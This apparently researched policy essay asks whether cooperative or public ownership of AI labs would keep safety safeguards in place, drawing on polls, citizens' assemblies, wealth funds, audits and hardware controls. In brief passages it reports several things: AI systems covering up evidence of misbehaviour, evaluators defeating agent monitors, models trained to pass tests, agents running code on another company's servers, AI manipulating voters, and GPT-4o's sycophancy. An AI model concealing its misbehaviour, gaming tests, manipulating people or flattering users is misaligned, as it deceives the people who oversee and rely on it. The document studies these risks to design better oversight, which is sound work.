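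For a numerical safety standard, Bachmann and colleagues suggest using the median. Suppose five members are asked what share of dangerous requests a model may answer and still be fit for release, and they say 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 50%. The median is 2%. If the most permissive member exaggerates and says 100%, the median stays at 2%, whereas the average rises from 11.6% to 21.6%. If members set the standard before the model is built, their choices also fall along a line from strict to permissive, so a voting cycle is less likely than in a late argument over whether to release the model. But Bachmann and colleagues know of no established method for fairly deciding both which dangers to measure and how much of each to accept.

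For a constitution, they recommend the methods used to elect committees, some of which give a group with a fifth of the votes roughly a fifth of the seats. They criticise Anthropic's experiment for offering no such formal guarantees. But allocating principles in proportion to votes could make the constitution contradict itself. If a fifth of the members opposed all refusals and chose a fifth of the principles, the model would be instructed both to refuse dangerous requests and to fulfil them.

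Their most practical suggestion is a test of whether public input makes any difference. A developer could run the system with and without one person's stated preferences and count how often taking part left that person worse off. The developer could also compare the system's answers with those it gives without anyone's preferences. Huang and colleagues had no comparable test of whether their model followed the public's wishes.

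Bachmann and colleagues want the public involved from the decision to build a system through to its use. This would include setting a binding standard for release and, if necessary, deciding separately whether the system has met it. They warn that developers can use technical requirements as an excuse to ignore public opinion. They do not recommend a single procedure, and they haven't tried their methods on a real group of people.

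### How governments treated citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies, made up mostly of residents chosen by lot, provide a longer record of what happens when ordinary people advise a powerful institution. Unlike participants in the AI exercises, assembly members spend several weekends hearing from experts and debating one another.

Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014, had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. When a later assembly of 99 citizens voted on abortion, 64% of those voting supported making it available without restricting the reasons for it. Neither body could change the constitution. Parliament had to agree to a referendum, and voters then decided.

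Between 2015 and 2024, six proposals that originated in Irish assemblies reached a referendum, and voters approved three of them. They legalised same-sex marriage in 2015 with 62% in favour, removed the constitutional ban on abortion in 2018 with 66%, and removed the offence of blasphemy later that year. They rejected a lower minimum age for the president in 2015 and two amendments on family and care in 2024. The government's wording of the care amendment was weaker than the assembly wanted. The convention also supported lowering the voting age, but the government never held the referendum it had promised.

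France made a bigger promise but did less to keep it. President Emmanuel Macron told the 150 members of the Citizens' Convention for the Climate that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The convention made 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways, and accepted the rest.

Ministers and parliament then weakened many of the convention's proposals. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. The environmental news site Reporterre estimated in 2021 that the government had adopted about 10% of the proposals unchanged. The government's own figure was much higher because it included measures it had partly adopted or was still preparing. The convention's members rated the government's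 response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

Macron's promise sounded like level 3 in the Democracy Levels framework, but in practice the convention was barely above level 1. The Irish assemblies had no more formal power than the convention, yet several of their proposals became part of the constitution because binding referendums followed. An AI collective could copy this by having a small, well-informed assembly write a safeguard and the full membership vote on it. The failed Irish referendums show that the members may reject the assembly's proposal, particularly if someone changes its wording before the vote.

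### Who votes when members have power

A vote of the full membership also depends on members taking part. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for local ownership, reported in 2016 that in more than 70% of America's rural electric cooperatives, fewer than a tenth of members vote in board elections.

At a turnout of 8%, just over 4% of members can control the board, so a small organised group could easily take over, even though turnout may be low because members are happy with their electricity supply. The risk would be greater for an AI cooperative, because a company that wanted looser safeguards might pay people to join and vote. The cooperative could require a minimum turnout to remove a safeguard, though the same requirement for adding one could make new safeguards difficult to pass.

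Many blockchain organisations give each digital token a vote, so people can gain more votes by buying more tokens. The research company Chainalysis studied ten large organisations of this kind in 2022 and found that less than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. These organisations are more like companies with a few large shareholders than like cooperatives.

They also show what can go wrong when software carries out a vote automatically. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for a few seconds and used it to get more than two-thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, a blockchain finance project. The attacker then approved their own proposal to transfer the project's funds, and Beanstalk lost about $182 million. A short delay or a limited veto would have given the other members a chance to stop the transfer.

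### The case against more participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that involving more people in more decisions about AI is the wrong aim. He thinks many of these decisions do not need special democratic approval. Where the public does have a legitimate interest, parliaments, courts and regulators already exist to represent it, so new forms of participation would partly duplicate their work.

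Participation also takes time and money, and people with demanding jobs or children can spare less of both, which can create new injustices. Himmelreich adds that a process focused on AI can miss moral problems outside its narrow question, and that participation is a poor remedy for the injustices that motivate calls for it. He would rather make the agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

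The turnout figures support his concern about the burden of participation. His argument that AI decisions need no special approval is less convincing for the most serious safety risks, because an unsafe release could kill people who never agreed to anything. Existing institutions could still be the right ones to prevent such a release. Ovadya and colleagues accept that government action is crucial but don't think it is enough. They argue that AI companies can act faster than governments, have better information and operate across borders, and that governments may be undemocratic.

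Supporters of collective ownership can argue that if rich AI companies can weaken their regulators, as Furendal fears, better agencies will not be enough. Public participation has a similar weakness, since Anthropic and OpenAI were free to ignore any answers they disliked. Collective ownership could make the public's decision binding.

However, it would not create more willing voters, and Himmelreich objects to mass participation rather than to public ownership. One could answer both Himmelreich and Furendal by having an accountable public agency own the shares and make the decisions, so that millions of people would not have to vote on safeguards. Such an agency would be much like the commission in Sanders's bill, and it too would depend on whoever had won the last election.

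## Would the members choose strong safeguards?

When a safeguard requires sacrifices, public or cooperative owners would keep it only if enough of them wanted it. In polls, Americans favor holding AI companies to safety standards by large margins. But poll respondents give up nothing by answering, while members of a collective might have to give up a product they enjoy or part of a yearly payment.

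### What Americans tell pollsters

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC published a poll on 8 October 2026 in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

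The July break-in at Hugging Face does not explain this result. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that in February, 63% of Americans already said AI was advancing too quickly.

Support for safeguards depends a good deal on the options a poll offers, and three polls from September 2026 show the range. The figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, which reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll; and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), which reports a Politico poll.

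| Poll | Sample and dates | Question | Cautious answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% | 9% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults, four days to 20 September | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% | 13% |
| Politico | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September | Should AI development pause or continue? | 48% | 31% |

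Quinnipiac also gave people four options for the pace of development. Only 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters in which mandatory standards were more popular than every alternative offered, including a ban. A collective whose members held these views would probably vote for compulsory testing, but a vote to halt a model they were looking forward to would be much closer.

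Americans agree far less about who should be in charge. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 28% of 1,001 registered voters would leave oversight to the technology industry, 26% to state governments, 24% to Congress and 11% to the president. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "None of the above". More than half of those who picked an institution chose a multinational or public-private partnership. Neither survey offered a cooperative or a citizens' assembly as an option.

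The best-known figure on support for citizen panels comes from One Project, which campaigns for them. Its *How to Make AI Serve the Public* cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels "helping set AI rules", with similar support among Trump and Biden voters. One Project doesn't give the date, the sample or the full question. "Helping" could mean anything from advising a regulator to overruling a company, so the figure is weak evidence of support for binding decisions.

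A cooperative of keen AI users would probably be less cautious than the general public. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March. Even among heavy users, more were negative about AI (34%) than positive (23%), but the gap was wider among people who did not use it (46% and 11%).

### Do people change their minds after a briefing?

People often answer poll questions they have barely thought about. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefings, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again.

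Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several forums on AI. In one about chatbots, organised with Meta, participants changed some opinions significantly but kept others despite every counterargument (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). The views of participants who had used chatbots and those who had not became more similar.

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they favoured using agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of using them for medical and financial tasks, but were open to it if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies helped organise the forum, although academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials. The participants seem to have treated safeguards as a condition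 for using AI more widely, and a developer would find that condition easier to accept than a halt.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a third forum, held in October 2025. It had a stronger design because it compared 202 participants from across the country with a control group of 273 who did not deliberate. But the participants discussed software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. None of the three forums asked people whether they would give up a profitable release to avoid a risk of catastrophe.

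The closest evidence on graver dangers concerns weapons. In summer 2025, the Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults the strongest arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, and 74% supported the treaty, down from 81% a year earlier. The survey asked for opinions only after the briefing, so we cannot know from it whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. The result suggests that most people will still back a strict rule after hearing a good case against it.

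### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's users have already helped to weaken one safeguard, and then to reverse a decision that would have removed a flattering model.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it praised almost anything they told it, including bad ideas and delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the training signal that limited flattery. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it, and OpenAI went with those favourable results even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Rating answers is a kind of voting, and users had in effect voted for a model that was worse for them.

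On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested immediately. Some had built their work around the old model, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and OpenAI did so.

Later that month the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. Seven more lawsuits in November, several of them over suicides, alleged that the company had released the model despite warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, it said, only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, but this time the company did not give in.

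The protesters were a small minority, and many had reasonable complaints, such as the lack of notice. They were also objecting to a change in a chatbot's personality, which is very different from demanding help with a pathogen. Still, they got their way in August because they cared intensely and most other users did not. The same could happen in a cooperative with low turnout, because members who had lost something they used every day would vote, while those who mildly preferred the safeguard might not.

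OpenAI could also ignore the second protest without serious consequences. An elected board might have found that harder, especially if the people who loved the model were the most active members.

### A thousand dollars a year

A public fund would add a financial reason to resist safeguards. Sanders's office expects $350 billion a year from the proposed AI fund, which would be a little over $1,000 for each American if the government paid it all out in cash.

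Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier think a stake like this would put the public's financial interest in conflict with its safety. Their example in Schneier on Security is the chipmaker Nvidia. If its value rose from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the public's holding would double too, so the fund's managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. The government would have a reason to relax regulations, tolerate the exploitation of workers and encourage AI even where it was unsuitable. Sanders and Schneier suspect that some AI billionaires are open to public ownership because they could expect to gain more from friendlier policy than they would lose in stock.

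The payment might be much smaller than $1,000. Wilkins and Tucker, who support public shareholding, expect the companies' dividends to total only tens of billions of dollars a year. At $50 billion, each American would get about $150. To pay the full $1,000, the fund would have to sell shares, which would make the conflict worse. Dividends come out of profits already earned, but a share's price depends on what investors expect, and it can fall as soon as a company announces that it is holding back a model.

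Americans don't seem especially eager for cash. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (Blue Rose Research, 2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March 2026 on how the government should protect workers from losing jobs to AI. Some 54% chose creating well-paid jobs, and only 17% chose giving people money directly. However, people often value a payment more once they have it and someone proposes to take it away, and Alaska has tested this for over forty years.

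### What Alaska and Norway did with their oil money

Alaska puts at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into the Permanent Fund, which invests the money around the world. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend, which was about $1,000 in 2025.

Alaskans defend the dividend fiercely. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and 83% said no. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker halved the dividend to help close a budget gap. Two years later Mike Dunleavy was elected governor on a promise to restore it in full. One Project admires the fund's durability, since people fight to keep institutions that improve their lives. But they might fight just as hard against a safeguard that reduced the payment.

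It is harder to say whether the dividend makes Alaskans friendlier to oil companies. They voted in 2014 to keep a tax cut for the industry, and in 2020 about 58% of voters rejected a tax increase. Both results fit Sanders and Schneier's theory, but oil also supplies jobs and pays for much of the state government, and the companies spent heavily on both campaigns. Nearly everyone gets the dividend, so researchers have no comparable group of Alaskans without it. The fund's income also now comes mostly from shares and bonds, so another oil well would add little to a resident's dividend.

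Research on other payments suggests that paying people does not necessarily make them support a policy. Canada and Switzerland have returned carbon tax revenue to residents, but Matto Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) found little evidence that the payments made the tax more popular. Many recipients underestimated the payment or did not know they were getting one. Alaska's dividend, by contrast, arrives as a separate, well-publicised sum, and an AI dividend probably would too.

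Norway's government depends on oil companies mainly because of its oil income, which comes mostly from a 78% tax on their profits, the state's direct shares in oil fields, and its 67% stake in Equinor, the national oil company. Sanders and Schneier cite Norway as an example and consider its government dependent on the oil companies in its wealth fund, but the fund invests only abroad and owns small stakes in thousands of companies.

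The Norwegian state behaves differently in its two roles as a shareholder. Wilkins and Tucker point out that the government has told the fund to press all of the more than 7,000 companies it invests in to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. At Equinor, where much more Norwegian income is at stake, the state has voted against other shareholders' proposals for a stricter climate strategy. Guri Bang and Bård Lahn's *From oil as welfare to oil as risk?* (2020) describes how Norwegian politicians long defended oil production as the basis of the welfare state. Critics had more success when they began to argue that depending on oil was a financial risk.

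Norway has also restrained its oil industry at some cost. It has taxed carbon emissions from offshore production since 1991, and it has kept drilling out of the waters around the Lofoten islands, which may hold more than a billion barrels. The islands have valuable cod fisheries and a tourist trade, so people who could see what they could lose strongly influenced the decision. But the government continues to license new exploration elsewhere. Norway's record suggests that public owners will accept rules that make a profitable business cleaner, and will sometimes put a particular place off limits, but find it very hard to shrink the business.

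In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the fund's system of ethical exclusions while a committee reviewed the rules. The government feared that the existing rules could force the fund to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their dealings with Israel. Those shares made up a large part of the fund's value. This is close to what Sanders and Schneier predict, even though Norway owned only a small percentage of each company.

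### Three replies

Taxing AI companies would not avoid this temptation, as defenders of the fund can point out. Sanders and Schneier would rather tax the energy that data centres use, or tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Either tax would bring in more money as people used more AI, and Norway's oil tax shows how attached a government can become to such revenue. Shares probably still create a stronger temptation, because a government that owns them gains as soon as investors expect growth. A tax can also discourage the activity it taxes.

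The public would also bear the harm, as the people of Lofoten would have done. Suppose a safeguard cut the fund's payout by a tenth, costing each American about $100 a year. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.7 million in 2024. By that standard, the safeguard is worth $100 if it reduces a person's yearly risk of death by more than about 1 in 137,000, or roughly 2,500 deaths a year across the country. A founder who stood to lose billions from the same safeguard would get the same protection and might well reject it. Spreading ownership widely therefore improves the owners' incentives, provided they believe the risk is real. A small change in the odds of a disaster is harder for them to see than $100 in a bank account. Also, about 96% of the world's people would share the danger without owning any of the fund.

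The third reply is to separate the votes from the income. Wilkins and Tucker consider the money a fairly small part of the case for public shareholding, and care more about votes and board seats. Trustees with no stake in the payout could cast the votes, and a rule could keep the payment steady. Alaska bases the yearly withdrawal from its fund on the fund's average value over five years. If an AI fund did the same and a safeguard cut its value by a tenth, a $1,000 payment would fall by only about $20 in the first year. The fund could also swap some of its AI shares for a mix of other shares, but it would lose votes.

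These arrangements would weaken the temptation, but whoever appoints the trustees would still answer to voters who want their money. Politicians can also change what a fund uses its votes for. Wilkins and Tucker note that a bill before Alaska's legislature would direct the state's fund to oppose sustainability standards. They want Congress to oversee votes cast on the public's behalf as closely as it oversees regulation.

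### Could an AI talk the members out of it?

A developer that wanted looser safeguards could also use its own product to campaign for them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

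An AI can also influence people without openly arguing with them. In *Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. These people leaned towards the assistant's side in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

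A shift on an opinion scale does not translate directly into votes, and members might refuse to talk to a campaigning chatbot. The 86% support for independent standards in Quinnipiac's poll would also be very hard to overturn through persuasion, but the 48% to 31% lead for a pause in Politico's poll would disappear if 9 in every 100 people changed sides.

The other side can see open persuasion and answer it, with its own AI if it can afford one. A collective could give both sides equal access to members before a vote and forbid a developer from campaigning through the product under discussion. It would have more trouble with members who asked their usual chatbot how to vote, because the company whose safeguard was in question might have trained that chatbot.

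## How could a collective detect a breach and stop it?

Members who voted for a strict safeguard, and kept it when it cost them money, would still have to detect any breach and stop the model before it did much harm. An owner is better placed than an outsider to do both, because it can demand records and have servers turned off.

### What members would need to see

A safeguard can fail for months without anyone outside the company noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the company's conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in its Risk Report of August 2026. A member of a collective would not have found the problem by testing the public chatbot, but a log showing whether the classifiers had run on each conversation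 would have revealed it on the first day.

Members would therefore need usage logs that cover staff, contractors and AI agents as well as customers. They would also need test results for every model, including those the company never releases. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The public knows them only by codenames such as "Model 3".

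A collective can learn little from safety test results without training records, because a developer could train a model to pass the tests and nobody would know. The records show how much compute a training run used, what data went into it and what behaviour it rewarded.

Thousands of members can't read 133 million conversations, and customers wouldn't want them to, so the members would appoint auditors and depend on what the auditors could see. The logs might also be wrong. In October 2026 the evaluator METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should protect their recording tools as carefully as their most critical security systems.

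### What outside evaluators see now

METR's access has grown quickly. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' chains of thought, the unedited reasoning they write before answering. METR staff also spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

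Outsiders can catch weak reasoning too. METR (2026) judged in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

METR's assessment of November 2026 went deeper and also showed how little of such work may reach the public. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and whether AI was the cause. It worked on the company's data from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its list of what it saw, which included scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, internal surveys, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews avoided particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered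 too sensitive. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and say whether its conclusions depended on the removed material, but it could not restore that material. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself thinks the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

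Anthropic's reason for the cuts is that the details would show rivals how to speed up. That would still apply if the public owned the company, because anything published to millions of members would also reach every competitor. A collective could instead send the full report to a few dozen elected delegates, who would be bound to secrecy and would tell the members whether the published version was fair. Anthropic already lets at least 200 employees read its unredacted Risk Reports, so it evidently thinks that many people can read them without the details leaking.

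A public fund with seats on the company's board could get the unredacted report without the subpoena that thezvi wants Congress to issue. In Delaware, a director can see almost any company record, while an ordinary shareholder must show a proper purpose and gets mainly board papers and other formal documents.

A collective could also give the auditor more power. METR cannot make a company do anything. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it needs the companies to give it access. If the members hired the auditor, they could require that a finding like the one in May suspend a release until the board answered it. The auditor would still see mostly what the staff chose to hand over, and a determined developer could probably mislead it for a while.

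### Who protects an employee who speaks up?

Auditors visit for a few weeks, while employees are at the company all year and know which records to ask for. But employees risk their careers if they report a problem.

California's SB 53 has the most specific protection for AI whistleblowers in the United States. It bars a frontier developer from punishing an employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. A contract cannot take this right away. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and inform the directors every quarter.

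SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson with the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking, and a dangerous decision may be legal. SB 53 also does not cover contractors, who might have been the first to notice that the bioweapon classifiers were off. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

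European law covers more people. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, former staff and shareholders. They may go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger to the public is imminent. In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors nationwide.

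None of these laws was written for reports to a cooperative's members. An engineer at a publicly owned laboratory who showed test results to a meeting of citizens could still breach a confidentiality agreement. The owner could fix this with a clause in every contract that lets workers show any record to an elected safety committee. Even then, worker-owners might hesitate to report a danger, because delaying a product would cost their colleagues money. A right to report danger also gives workers less power than a right to stop work.

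### Splitting the key

Once members know about a breach, they need a way to stop the model without the cooperation of whoever committed it. One method is to encrypt the weights and split the key among several people, so that nobody can unlock the model alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard technique for splitting a key in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line 7 + 5x. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Each holder gets one point on the line.

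| Holder | x | 7 + 5x | Share (remainder after dividing by 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 17 | 6 |
| Carla | 3 | 22 | 0 |

The key is the line's value at x = 0. Ana and Ben see the line rise by 5 between their points, from 1 to 6. One step back from Ana's point is 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 on the eleven-hour clock. Ben and Carla see the line go from 6 to 0, a change of −6, which is also 5 on the clock. Two steps back from Ben's point is 6 − 10 = −4, or 7 again. Ana and Carla are two steps apart and see a change of −1, which is 10 on the clock, so each step is 5 and they also get 7.

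On her own, Ana knows only that the line passes through 1 at x = 1. If the key were 0, a slope of 1 would fit. If it were 4, a slope of 8 would fit, because 4 + 8 = 12, which leaves 1 when divided by 11. Each of the eleven possible keys fits exactly one slope, so she can't rule out any of them from her share alone. A real key is nearly 80 digits long, and if more than two holders must agree, a curve replaces the line.

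Key-sharing protects a model in storage. A thief who copies the encrypted file can't use it, one bribed or threatened holder can't release it, and the group can lose one share without losing the model. The number of shares required also determines how many holders it takes to block a release. It takes any two holders if two of three shares are required, and any three if five of seven are required. Whoever creates the key has to destroy their own copy, or the holders have to generate it jointly.

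Key-sharing protects a model only while its weights stay encrypted. A computer cannot run encrypted weights by this method, so the holders must first combine their shares and decrypt them. A company with millions of customers keeps decrypted copies on thousands of chips all day. An administrator who copies one of them has the whole model and can run it without the holders' shares. A collective might reasonably use key-sharing for a finished model that members have not yet approved for release, but it would do little to protect a model already in service.

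### Chips that run only with permission

Hardware could close this gap by keeping the unencrypted weights where nobody can reach them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, describes a design called flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee" processor, and everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through that processor. It would encrypt the weights before they left the enclosure, so that only other approved devices could decrypt them. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

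The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run or a requirement that a model run only with its safeguards on. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains how a group would control those rules. Each of a few "approvers" would have to digitally sign every change, which would expire after perhaps three months. If nobody renewed it, the chips would lock. A majority could extend the existing rules while the group argued about new ones, so that no single approver could win concessions by threatening to let the chips lock.

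Aarne and Petrie have states in mind as approvers, but a collective's elected trustees could hold the signing keys instead. Like states, they would have to choose how many of them must sign a new restriction. If all must sign, the trustee least worried about the danger decides how strict the rules are. If a majority is enough, it can use the chips against the minority. Aarne and Petrie also consider letting any approver block renewal, so that development continues only while everyone consents. This is by far the safest arrangement for a dangerous model, though one trustee could threaten to block renewal to win unrelated concessions.

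Three months is too long in an emergency, since OpenAI's agents needed only three days in July 2026 to get from the start of their exercises to running code on another company's servers. The trustees would need permissions that lapsed within hours, but then a missed meeting could shut down a service that a hospital relied on. The chip also couldn't judge a user's intent. Petrie and colleagues point out that it couldn't distinguish a search for software flaws meant to repair them from one meant to exploit them.

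*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes using similar hardware to let the people affected by an AI agent decide, each period, whether it gets any computing time. Supporters and objectors spend a voting currency. The system takes the square root of each person's spending, adds up the roots on each side and squares the total, so many small contributions can outweigh one large one. If five supporters spend 4 units each, their side scores (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)², or 100. If one objector spends 36 units, the opposing side scores 36, so the agent runs.

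This keeps a rich member from buying the result, but the lone objector might be the engineer who had seen the evidence. Chandra and colleagues limit their scheme to agents whose mistakes people can reverse, and let an outside safety limit override any vote. They say the main unsolved problem is that the agent itself could manipulate the voters.

None of this hardware is ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 proposed mechanisms and put on-chip metering, including flexHEG designs, among those that still need research and have no working prototype. The obstacles are making it secure and getting it into use, not space on the chip, since one design would take up less than 1% of a leading Nvidia chip. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If work had started when Ansari wrote, in April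 2026, the system would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that existing chips would keep working outside the system for a long time. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, models would change a great deal before then.

### Turning off the servers

A collective that runs its own model can stop a breach much more simply, by shutting down the servers. This works today if no copy of the model has left them. It is harder when someone else owns the computers, as when a developer rents them from a cloud company.

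For billing, cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power they draw. Ansari reports that software using this kind of data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. The provider could therefore quite easily spot a sudden large training run that the members never approved, but a few dangerous requests to a finished model would be harder to detect.

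Providers can also withdraw service. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. It acted because journalists found the breach, and the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere before Microsoft disabled the services.

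A customer cut off by one cloud provider can split the work among several, as Ansari warns, or go abroad. This is fairly easy for someone who only wants to run a model, but much harder for a developer that needs tens of thousands of closely linked chips for training, because few companies can supply them. A cut-off therefore works better for preventing the training of a new model than for stopping the use of an existing one.

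Cloud companies may not want to suspend an AI developer's servers, because Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent it computing, and Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI. A collective owner would want a contract requiring the provider to suspend the servers whenever named trustees ordered it, without asking the managers. A community without such a contract may have its best chance to intervene earlier, in a local vote on whether to allow the data centre.

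### Ostrom's rules for sharing

Villages have policed shared property for centuries without relying on owners or governments to do it. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gains from adding an animal while everyone bears the damage. Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had avoided this, and in 1990 she identified eight design principles that the lasting ones tended to share. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies these principles to AI, though most of them only partly fit a frontier model.

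| Ostrom's principle | How well it fits a frontier model |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | A data centre has them, but the people at risk could be anyone |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match what people take to what they contribute | Fees can follow use, but the danger from one user may bear no relation to the fee |
| People affected by the rules can help change them | Members can vote, while most people at risk are not members |
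| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Possible if auditors work for the members and see the private logs |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Suitable for late reports, useless after a leak of the weights |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A standing panel could rule on whether a model had failed a test |
| Governments respect the group's right to make its own rules | Doubtful, given how the Pentagon treated Anthropic's limits on Claude |
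| Larger systems organised in layers | Essential, because rival developers lie outside any one collective |

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and concluded that Ostrom's principles were well supported. They also split some of the principles, separating monitoring of users from monitoring of the resource. A collective that governs AI would have to monitor both the people who run the model and the model itself, since either could cause a breach. But the studies mostly concern forests, fisheries and irrigation. They also can't easily show that the rules caused the success, because a village whose people trust one another may find it easier both to make rules and to look after its forest.

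Monitoring often took little effort in these communities because the people harmed by cheating were there to notice it. In the Turkish port of Alanya, Ostrom described about a hundred fishers who drew lots for the fishing spots each September and moved along one place a day. A fisher who took someone else's spot would meet its rightful user that morning. But copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so no member would find it missing. If a stranger then uses the copy in an attack, the victims may live on another continent and never learn which model the attacker used.

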